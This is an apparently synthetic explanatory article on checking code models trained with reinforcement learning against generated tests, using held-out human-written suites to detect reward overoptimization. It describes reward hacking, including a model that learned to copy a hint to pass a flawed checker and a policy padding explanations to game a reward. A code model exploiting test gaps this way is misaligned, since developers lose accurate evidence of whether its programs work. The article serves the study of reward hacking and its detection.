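# Held-out human-written tests as a check on code models trained with generated tests

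## Tests as reward, and what it means to keep a suite back

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing code and text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs each one against tests, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. Each test gives the program an input and checks what the program does with it. Good tests take skilled people a long time to write, and this training can use tens of thousands of problems, so developers often have a language model write the tests too.

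Model-written tests contain mistakes, so a wrong program may pass them. The score that training optimizes can then rise while the programs get no better. One way to detect this is to keep a second set of tests, written by people, out of training and run it on the model's programs as training goes on. Researchers who train chatbots against a learned model of human preferences have long made a similar comparison, and call the problem reward-model overoptimization. For code, researchers disagree about whether the check is necessary, whether scarce human tests would be more useful in training, and what a difference between the two scores proves. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know how a test result changes the model and exactly which two scores are being compared.

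### From a test result to a change in the model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. Each problem comes with a finite list of tests. The model being trained, called the policy, reads the problem statement and writes a program, which scores 1 on each test it passes and 0 on each test it fails. The developer chooses how to turn these scores into a reward. A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes 15 of 20 tests gets 0.75.

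Li and colleagues trained three models with each kind of reward and found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed did not reliably improve the final result over a binary reward for passing them all. The fraction seems more informative on hard problems, where no program may pass every test. But it can give a brute-force program that passes most of a suite a higher reward than a program that is one small fix away from correct and fails most of it. The arithmetic below uses the binary reward.

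The reward does not go into the update directly. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, the policy writes a group of n programs for the same problem, and the method compares each with the rest of its group. If the rewards are r₁, …, rₙ, the advantage of program i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / (std(r₁, …, rₙ) + ε)

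where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of the text in programs with a positive advantage and lowers it in programs with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. The slightly changed policy then writes new programs, and the cycle starts again. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce it to four steps: sample, score, normalize, update.

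Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a problem and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If four pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem at that step. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone pass count for so much, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases.

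The advantage calculation uses only the rewards, so two programs in the same group that both earned a 1 get the same advantage, even if one is correct and the other is not.

### How generated tests enter

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *ACECODER* that few developers of code models had tried reinforcement learning because large problem sets with reliable tests were scarce. The largest set they knew of had 25,000 problems, collected from programming-competition websites. They therefore had models write the tests. Newer pipelines have overtaken theirs, but theirs is simple enough to show where the errors come in.

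Zeng and colleagues started from 124,000 Python questions in three public datasets, each with a solution attached. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question in the style of the interview-practice site LeetCode. The same prompt told it to "imagine" around 20 tests from its understanding of what the program should do, so it predicted the expected outputs without running a program. Zeng and colleagues found severe hallucinations among these tests. To filter them, they had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a program for each rewritten question, and they deleted every test that this program failed. They also dropped any question with fewer than five tests left, because it might be too ambiguous. That left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests, about 16 per question.

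The filter compares unchecked tests with an unchecked program. If the program is correct, the filter removes the wrong tests, but if the program reflects the same misreading of the question as the tests, the filter keeps the wrong tests and removes any correct ones. Zeng and colleagues say the benefit is that the surviving tests agree with one another and so "point to the same implicit program", but that program may not be the one the question asked for. The filter also only deletes tests, so it cannot add one for a case that GPT-4o-mini left out.

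Reinforcement learning used the quarter of the questions with lower pass rates and higher variance, sampled eight programs for each, and scored each program with the binary reward. The algorithm was Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, does not use a separate model to estimate the value of each step. Training a 7-billion-parameter base model for 80 steps raised its score on HumanEval-Plus, a public benchmark of short Python problems, from 53.0 to 78.0 percent. The version of the same model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions gained an average of 0.7 points across benchmarks, and its HumanEval-Plus score fell from 86.0 to 84.8 percent.

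Later pipelines try to reduce wrong expected outputs and missing test cases. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gets its expected outputs by running "oracle programs", existing solutions that ought to be correct. For 6.62 percent of 32,500 problems, all of these solutions were wrong. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) focus on missing cases. They collect nearly correct programs, which pass some of the existing tests and fail others, and prompt a model for inputs that break them. This produces about 200 tests per problem, up from about 100 in the dataset they built on. Because they still expect some bad tests to remain, they also soften the reward function.

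### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A test has a setup, an input and an oracle, which judges the result. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a suite can pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones. A function must return its input in sorted order and leave the original list unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list has too little coverage, so it will pass a program that also rearranges the original. If some items have equal sorting keys and the test expects them in an order that the requirement never fixed, the expected output is wrong and the test will fail correct programs.

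A false positive is a wrong program that the reward tests accept, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that they accept. A false negative is a correct program that they reject, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct programs that they reject. *AetherCode* (2025) measures the validity of tests by the share of correct solutions that pass, which is one minus the false-negative rate, and their coverage by the share of incorrect solutions that fail, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

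Thin coverage produces false positives. Wrong expected outputs produce false negatives, but they also accept any program that makes the same mistake. For example, if a problem statement calls for an error on an empty list but a generated test expects 0, every correct program fails that test. Under a binary reward, one such test among twenty is enough to deny the reward to every correct program and give it to a program whose only bug is returning 0 there.

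Simply adding tests is not a reliable fix either. A program must pass every test, so extra tests can only cause more programs to be rejected. This can lower the false-positive rate, but it can also raise the false-negative rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives an example of each. On one training problem, the generated tests removed a large group of false positives while rejecting almost no correct programs. On another, they caught a false positive, but their inputs were so demanding that most of the correct solutions ran out of time.

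The effect of a wrong reward on the policy depends on the other rewards in the group. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, traced this in SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from GitHub. Its tests come from the original developers' code changes, but they feed into GRPO the same way generated tests do. If the tests reject every reasonable program, all rewards are 0 and the task only wastes computing time. If they reject some correct programs and accept others, the policy learns whatever detail separates the two. One task asked for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight programs in one group added a warning. The two that passed used that sentence, and four of the other six failed only because their wording differed.

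False positives do the most damage when the group has no correct program to share the reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on short Python problems with about three tests each. In 11.9 to 13.9 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every passing program was a false positive. All of the positive advantage in such a group goes to wrong programs, and if only one program in a group of eight passes, it gets the +2.65 calculated above.

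### The gap

Let a be the policy's true accuracy, the share of its programs that are correct. Let p be the false-positive rate and q the false-negative rate. Correct programs earn the reward unless the tests wrongly reject them, and wrong programs earn it when the tests wrongly accept them, so

training reward = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p

Rad and colleagues use an equivalent formula, written in terms of the share of bad programs. Subtracting the true accuracy gives the gap:

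gap = (1 − a)p − aq

False positives raise the reward above the accuracy, a, and false negatives lower it. In practice nobody observes a, so the pass rate on the held-out suite is a proxy for it, though human-written suites have errors too.

Here are three invented cases, all with q = 0.05. The top row represents the start of training, and the other two represent points where a run might end up.

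| Case | a | p | Training reward | Gap | Share of rewarded programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 32% |
| The policy improves | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 17% |
| Wrong programs pass more often | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 44% |

The training reward rises from 0.56 to 0.69 in one run and to 0.68 in the other, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell the runs apart. Yet one run increases the number of problems the policy solves by half, while the other does not increase it.

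The gap does distinguish them here, but it is a less reliable measure than it looks. In the run where the policy improved, the gap fell from 0.16 to 0.09 even though the tests' false-positive rate did not change, because there were fewer wrong programs for the tests to accept. The same effect can hide a decline in the tests. If accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the false-positive rate climbs from 0.3 to 0.475, the gap stays at 0.16. The gap can even be zero while a fifth of all wrong programs still earn full reward. This happens with an accuracy of 0.8, a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.05, because the false positives and false negatives cancel.

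So a developer should track the false-positive rate as well as the raw gap. This takes no extra test runs, but the developer has to record both verdicts for each program, whereas the gap needs only two averages. Among programs that fail the held-out suite, the share that passed the reward tests estimates the false-positive rate, p. Among those that pass the held-out suite, the share that failed the reward tests estimates the false-negative rate, q. Mistakes in the held-out suite carry over into both estimates.

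Papers use different denominators, and the choice affects what the result means. Zhang reports "FP mass", the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, in the last column of the table. It nearly halves when the policy improves, although the false-positive rate does not change. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise counts cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed every visible test would otherwise seem to have a cheating rate of zero. Dividing by the passing programs makes sense for studying how a model earns its reward, but measuring whether wrong programs are getting past the tests more easily requires dividing by the number of wrong programs.

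Even a suite's false-positive rate depends on which wrong programs the policy writes, and on which problems. Before training, Zhang audited 250 training problems and flagged 77 as leaky. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs on those 77 were wrong, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. With differences that large, the overall rate can change because the policy has learned to solve some problems and still fails on others, so it is worth recording the figures for each problem.

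Training rewards from two different test suites are not comparable. In their work on SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues wrote new tests for 143 tasks to catch false positives, and the training reward on those tasks came out about 13 points lower. When they rescored programs from runs that had never used the new tests, this time with those tests included, the reward dropped by about as much. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from the change in tests, and the policy had hardly changed.

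### Two meanings of "held out"

In most of machine learning, held-out data means examples that the model did not train on. With code there is a second thing to keep back. A developer can hold out whole problems, or can train on a problem and hold out some of the tests for it. These are different checks, and the phrase "held-out tests" covers both. Crossing them gives four scores:

| | Training problems | New problems |
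|---|---|---|
| **Reward tests (generated)** | The training reward | Pass rate on tests that the same pipeline wrote for problems outside training |
| **Human-written tests** | Held-out pass rate on the same programs | An ordinary benchmark score |

The left-hand column compares results for the same programs on the same problems, with only the tests changed. The difference isolates test error and is the gap defined above. Along the bottom row, the kind of test stays the same and the problems change. A drop there means the policy has failed to carry over what it learned, or the new problems are harder. Making the same comparison before training will show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

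A developer already has the training reward and a benchmark score, but the difference between them combines the effects of changing the tests and changing the problems. Running human-written tests on the training problems separates the two. Suppose the training reward is 0.68 and the benchmark score is 0.35. If the human-written tests give 0.40 on the training problems, then 0.28 of the difference comes from test error and 0.05 from the change of problems. If they give 0.63, then 0.05 comes from test error and 0.28 from the change of problems, so the developer should worry about memorization or difficulty and can mostly leave the tests alone.

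The right-hand column also isolates test error, on problems whose tests the policy never trained against, so it is a useful baseline. If wrong programs pass the generated tests more often on training problems than on new ones, and the two sets of problems are otherwise alike, training on those particular tests is probably the cause. False-positive rates are a better comparison here than raw gaps, because accuracy will usually differ between the columns and the gap changes with accuracy.

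The results in *ACECODER* belong in the bottom right-hand cell because they are scores on other benchmarks' problems. They are evidence of whether the policy improved, but not of how much of its reward went to wrong programs. *SpecBench* (2026) compares results within a column. Coding agents work from a specification with a public test suite, and a held-out suite then checks their work against the same specification. Both strong and weak models scored close to the maximum on the public tests, but the weaker models scored much lower than the stronger ones on the held-out tests.

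Zhang's experiment provides data for all four cells. The problems come from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three original tests each, to which the MBPP+ project had already added roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. (Here the thorough outside suite is the generated one, the reverse of the usual worry, but the same logic applies.) Zhang set aside 128 problems, trained on the other 250, and ran each training twice, changing only whether the reward came from the original tests or the extra ones. For the main model, the runs on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On new problems (the 128 plus 164 from another benchmark), the two sets of runs scored 0.20 points apart on the extra tests. Comparing the training reward of one run with the benchmark score of the other could not have separated the difference in reward from the difference in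 performance on new problems.

A developer should decide before the first run whether a program must pass both suites to count as correct when the suites do not overlap. In the same experiment, the original and extra tests have no test in common on 313 of the 378 problems, so a program can pass a hundred extra tests and fail one of the original three. Zhang counted such a program as correct. Requiring programs to pass both suites would give a lower accuracy and a different gap.

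The left-hand column requires human-written tests for the training problems, and developers turned to generated tests because they had none. But human-written tests for a random sample of the problems will do, provided that developers calculate the training reward on the same sample. With 400 problems and one program for each, a pass rate near 0.4 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the bottom two rows of the table of invented cases.

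A test suite stays held out only while nothing in training depends on it. Using it as reward breaks this, and so does using its results to delete bad generated tests or to pick training problems. Liang and colleagues accordingly draw independent evaluation as a step whose results are never used in generating tests. Less obviously, using the suite to choose which saved version of the policy to keep also breaks this. Zhang and colleagues made that choice on 100 tasks from a benchmark and reported their results on another 397. Each such use needs its own share of the human-written tests, which developers are short of.

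## The case for an outside check

The case for a held-out suite is that training is a search for programs that pass the generated tests, and a long enough search will find incorrect programs that pass them. Much of the evidence comes from chatbots, because chatbot researchers found an easy way to track both the reward and a better measure of quality at the same time.

### Proxy and gold

Chatbot developers often train against a reward model, a language model that takes a prompt and a reply and predicts how much a person would like the reply. By 2022 they knew that too much of this training could make the replies worse. Measuring this well would have required many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it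 to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the same replies with the gold model, without using the gold scores to train the policy.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy itself never changes, and a larger n means a harder search. The other method was reinforcement learning, which does change the policy. To compare different amounts of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 replies gives about 6 and picking from 60,000 gives about 10. With d as the square root of the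 KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures the gain from early optimization, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, the gain returns to zero at 4 times the value at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, even though the proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

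The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test than most curve fits do. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a reply about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisier than the averages, though. The best of 30,000 replies described a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge.

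Larger proxies and more training data both helped. In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy left α about the same and lowered β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on that distance. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a developer needs gold scores to choose a penalty that keeps the policy near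 the gold score's peak.

### What the 2026 work revises

The 2022 paper varied the amount of data behind the proxy but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a divergence of K, the best attainable gold gain grows like √min(log M, K). Once K passes roughly log M, the data cannot support any further gain, and moving the policy further only risks losing some. They tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and M from 600 to 300,000, and it fitted well. Under this law, more data helps slowly, since √log M grows by only 40 percent over that 500-fold increase. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies, and did not train a policy.

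Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories. The reward came from a language model that compares two stories and picks the better one. In one run, the policy and this judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from this judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge fell from 803 to 502.

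These are Elo ratings, and Raychev and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each judge, so the gap between 1972 and 502 is meaningless and only the direction of each rating's change matters. The 502 gold rating is also noisy, since it was still 577 ten steps earlier. The gold judge is itself a model trained on Reddit votes, so the run shows that the two judges' ratings diverged, but not what human readers would have thought.

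Some of their other results are less consistent with the 2022 findings. With judges that reasoned first, the largest policy peaked at step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made almost no difference, although they measured distance from the starting point rather than steps. In a separate set of runs, loosening the constraint that kept the policy close to its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122, so moving further away is not harmful in itself, at least within the range they tried.

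The most useful result for anyone who filters generated tests is that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version as a reward. The version that agreed with the gold labels 79.2 percent of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3 percent of the time. They measured agreement on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judge had to rate whatever the policy wrote next. A test generator's error rate on a fixed pool of programs could mislead a developer in the same way.

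### What a training log cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that monitoring the training run more closely cannot, in general, replace the gold score. They compare two cases with the same problems, tests, starting policy and training algorithm. In one case every program that passes the tests is correct, and in the other some of the passing programs are wrong. The tests return the same verdicts in both cases, so the rewards, the updates and anything else the developer could log follow the same distribution. An alarm computed from the log therefore goes off equally often whether or not some passing programs are wrong, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

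The proof allows the log to contain anything except information about correctness. A person who reads some of the programs adds that information, and so does another model that understands the problem. The proof therefore shows that the developer needs some evidence from outside the reward tests, but not that this evidence has to be a human-written test suite.

Moya and colleagues also work out when reward rises while correctness falls. Write r for the training reward and w for the share of rewarded programs that are wrong. If the tests never reject a correct program, the accuracy is a = r(1 − w), and it falls whenever

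r × (rate at which w rises) > (1 − w) × (rate at which r rises)

If the reward is 0.60 and 20 percent of the rewarded programs are wrong, accuracy is 0.48. A rise in reward to 0.66 would still mean lower accuracy if the wrong share grew past about 27 percent. In simulations of a simple learner, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. With 10 percent wrong, correctness rose along with reward. With 30 percent, it rose and then fell, and with 50 percent it fell from the beginning.

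Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model with GRPO to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint earned full reward. On new prompts, the trained model passed the checker 99.4 percent of the time but was correct only 2.2 percent of the time. The researchers had built the flaw in and had shown the model examples of copying before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows how far the two scores can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

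### From reward models to tests

A test suite judges a program by running it, so unlike a reward model's score, the verdict does not depend on how the program looks. This removes exploits such as writing longer answers because the reward model favors length, but a code model can still exploit whatever the suite does not check. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless groups unit tests with reward models, because both compress a rich goal into a simple score and so give the same score to very different behavior, such as a correct program and a wrong one that passes every test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that the standard analysis of GRPO, which shows that training raises the probability of success, holds for any pass/fail reward. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the tests accept, including false positives.

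The score is also bounded, and for best-of-n this changes the result. With a, p and q again standing for accuracy, false-positive rate and false-negative rate, but now for a single problem, the probability that a passing program is correct is

a(1 − q) / [a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p]

and n does not appear in it. For the invented starting case used earlier (0.4, 0.3 and 0.05), it comes to 68 percent. A single attempt is correct 40 percent of the time. Sampling more programs and submitting a random one of those that pass brings this up toward 68 percent, where it stays. A reward model can nearly always find some reply with a slightly higher score, which is how the tornado beat the sponge. Among programs that pass every test there is nothing higher to find, so the best-of-n curve levels off and does not come down.

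*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this kind of ceiling for code, with human-written tests as the filter. Weaker models could not match the best ones by sampling more, because the tests let too many wrong programs through. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. Once each accepted wrong program is penalized, more attempts become harmful, because the easy problems are solved within a few attempts and a program that passes on the remaining hard ones is more likely to be a false positive. The paper leaves open what happens when a model writes the tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its false-positive rate on three further benchmarks, but that result is also about selecting among sampled programs.

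Reinforcement learning is harder to reason about because it changes the programs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that, for mathematics problems, selection takes the single top-ranked answer while training averages the reward over a group of answers before updating the model, so the same errors need not hurt both equally. Training can lower a or raise p in the formula above, and then the 68 percent is no longer a fixed ceiling.

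A model can exploit a flawed reward even when the reward is bounded. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, by citing the features of the request that mattered. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could compute the true score exactly instead of relying on another proxy. One of their flawed rewards checked that the cited features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, listing eight in one case where three mattered. The flawed reward ended at 0.940 out of 1, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward had raised the true score to 0.871. The flawed reward also did damage in all ten repeat comparisons under other settings.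 The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but its size varied a good deal.

Their plain pass/fail reward checked only whether the model's explanation stated the right decision, and soon every explanation did. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all rewards in the group were equal, so the policy learned nothing. The true score drifted to 0.714. Easy tests could have the same effect on a code model, causing a plateau rather than a divergence. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) derives a limit on what a developer can lose by optimizing a bounded reward, but it assumes that the checker's verdicts stay within a fixed divergence of the true outcomes. A policy that moves toward the gaps in its tests can break that assumption.

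A test also makes the same mistake every time. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were the gold score plus independent random noise, then under fairly mild conditions, optimizing it would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score but would never lower the gold score. The gold score can fall only if there are errors that the policy can find again. Generated tests have such errors, because a bug that the suite misses earns full reward every time the policy writes it. False negatives recur too. In their work on tests built from faulty programs, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the raw generated tests as invalid, and they suspect that the bad ones they missed kept rejecting correct solutions to the same problems.

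Flaws in generated tests may spread less than flaws in a reward model. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a policy can exploit a weakness such as a bias toward long answers on all of them. What a policy learns from a missing test case in one problem will spread only if the generator leaves out the same kind of case elsewhere, as it might if its omissions are systematic. In Zhang's experiment, the errors seem to have stayed local, since leaky tests inflated the reward but barely changed the results on new problems.

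Finally, code has no gold model. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score was correct by definition and available for every reply, whereas a human-written suite covers only a finite list of inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program for a puzzle about removing pairs of neighboring elements that passed the whole benchmark suite but failed on a model-generated input. If the held-out suite and the reward tests miss the same cases, a policy can exploit those cases without creating a gap between its two scores. A gap is therefore evidence of a problem, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

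The design of the 2022 experiment also applies to tests. Developers can score the same outputs with a better measure that is never used as a reward, which is necessary because errors in the reward can't be detected from the reward alone. The finding that a better proxy delays the damage also applies, at least in principle. The curves are harder to apply. The peak in the best-of-n formula cannot occur with pass/fail tests. A peak is possible with reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to the open-ended scores of reward models, and none of the later papers fits it to a policy trained on executed tests or shows that a KL penalty would act like early stopping there. The formula is therefore not a reliable way to predict when a code model's true performance will start to fall.

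### ZeroCoder

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest direct evidence for code. It tests a method for improving a code model without human-written tests or solutions. The method mostly succeeded, but the simpler methods it was compared with provide evidence for the worry.

They trained three models with GRPO for 150 steps: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The problems came from APPS, which has 5,000 training problems. They dropped problems where the model's programs and tests produced too little variety in passes and failures, leaving 990 to 1,396 depending on the model. In the offline baseline, the untrained model wrote one fixed set of tests per problem in advance. The online baseline used new tests at each step. Both baselines rewarded a program only if it passed all the tests, and neither trained the model to write better tests.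 The scores below are percentages averaged over six sets of benchmark problems.

| Model | No training | Offline tests | Online tests | ZeroCoder, no labels (best version) | ZeroCoder, 10 labeled problems | Official tests and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| 4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| 7B | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

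All three models performed worse after training on generated tests than before it. The 7B model's score fell 10.4 percent with offline tests and 5.2 percent with online ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were weak from the start and that, as the model improved, they no longer distinguished correct programs from plausible wrong ones.

The direction is consistent, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Two of the six problem sets, the easiest and hardest APPS levels, have only 60 problems each. With offline tests, the 7B model solved 5 fewer of the easy problems and 8 fewer of the hard ones, and those 13 problems account for the entire drop in the average. On 300 problems from the Codeforces competition site, the same model solved about 7 more than before. With online tests, 6 hard problems account for nearly all of the loss. Fan and colleagues give no error bars, but another of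 their comparisons suggests how noisy the scores are. Adding ten problems with official tests to one version of ZeroCoder should have helped a little or made no difference, but the 7B score fell from 39.8 to 37.1. The online loss of 1.8 points is smaller than that 2.7-point drop, and the offline loss of 3.6 is not much larger.

The comparison with official tests is stronger. The 7B model gained 8.5 points when the official tests and solutions supplied the reward, so 150 steps of training on these problems do not in themselves damage the model. The 12-point difference between that run and the offline baseline is much larger than the apparent noise. Test quality may not explain all of that difference, though, because the official-test run also trained the model to write tests.

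These scores are on new problems, so they don't show reward going up while correctness goes down. For the training problems, Fan and colleagues report official test results only for ZeroCoder's programs, not for the baselines'.

ZeroCoder trains one model to write both the programs and the tests. Code-A1, which uses two models, argues that a single model can collude with itself, and self-play of this kind has collapsed in other experiments. For each problem, ZeroCoder's model attempts each task eight times, and every program runs on every test. A rule called a selector then uses the table of passes and failures to pick the programs that are probably correct. Those get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The simplest selector, MaxPass, picks the programs that pass the most tests. CodeT groups programs with identical results and picks the group with the strongest agreement. B⁴ uses Bayesian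 statistics, starting from fixed assumptions about such things as how often a wrong program passes a wrong test.

ZeroCoder also rewards a test if one of the selected programs passes it, and rewards it more if it catches copies of that program with small bugs inserted. In the version with ten labeled problems, removing the reward for catching bugs cut the 7B model's score from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above the untrained model, so the model learned little from tests rewarded only for agreeing with the programs.

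To check the selectors, Fan and colleagues sampled 300 training problems and, at successive points in the run, measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests. They call this share selection noise. It is very close to a held-out check because the official tests never supplied the reward. With the fixed selectors, selection noise fluctuated and sometimes rose. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift, meaning that a selector's assumptions suit the model at the start of training but fit it less well as its programs and tests change.

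The share of rewarded programs that are wrong should fall as a policy improves, so a rise is more significant than it looks. But all three models improved despite the drift, ending above their untrained scores with every fixed selector. A developer who stopped those runs at the first sign of rising noise could have lost those gains.

Fan and colleagues' remedy uses ten problems with reference solutions and official tests. Before every training step, they try 80 settings of B⁴'s assumptions on these problems and keep the setting whose chosen programs most often pass the official tests. This takes 2 percent of the training time. Selection noise stayed lower and steadier, and the 7B model reached 42.2, compared with 37.4 for the best fixed selector given the same ten problems. Using ten labeled problems worked about as well as using 50 or 100.

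Ten problems are enough for that job, which only requires a rough ranking of the settings, but far too few to measure a gap. With one program per problem and a pass rate near 0.4, the standard error is 15 percentage points for ten problems and still 5 points for a hundred.

The ten problems are not held out, either. Training uses their official tests to reward the policy directly whenever one of them comes up, and also to choose the setting that determines the reward on every other problem. If the policy gets better at these ten than at the rest, their pass rate will overstate its accuracy, and the selector will be tuned to a model that looks more reliable than it is. Checking for this requires official tests on problems used for neither purpose.

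## The case that imperfect tests do little harm

Researchers on all sides accept that generated tests contain mistakes. Those who worry less about the mistakes argue that training can succeed despite them, because a model learns from many thousands of graded programs and improves whenever correct programs earn the reward more often than wrong ones do. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) state this view in their title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where a verifier is anything that decides the reward, such as a test suite. If they are right, the errors that a held-out human-written suite reveals will often do little harm beyond wasting some of a developer's computing time.

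The results described earlier are mixed. The base model in *ACECODER* gained 25 points on HumanEval-Plus from tests whose expected outputs no person had checked, while the ZeroCoder baselines ended with lower scores than they started with. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which test errors do harm and whether generated tests contain them.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues give the argument its mathematical form. Suppose that every wrong program passes with the same probability p and every correct program fails with the same probability q, whatever the program looks like. The earlier formula for the training reward, a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p, then rearranges to

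training reward = p + Ja, where J = 1 − p − q

J is Youden's index, the share of correct programs that pass the tests minus the share of wrong programs that pass. It is 1 for perfect tests, 0 when correct and wrong programs pass equally often, and negative when wrong programs pass more often.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant p drops out and J remains. On average, the advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the invented starting case from earlier (accuracy 0.4, false-positive rate 0.3, false-negative rate 0.05), J is 0.65 and J/σ is 1.31, compared with 2.04 for perfect tests. The gap is about 64 percent as large as it would be with perfect tests, but it still pushes the policy toward correct programs.

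Rad and colleagues derive from this how accuracy changes over a run. If J is positive, accuracy climbs toward 100 percent on any problem that the policy sometimes solves. If J is zero, accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, it falls toward zero. As long as J stays positive, more errors slow the climb but don't change where it ends, a result they call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

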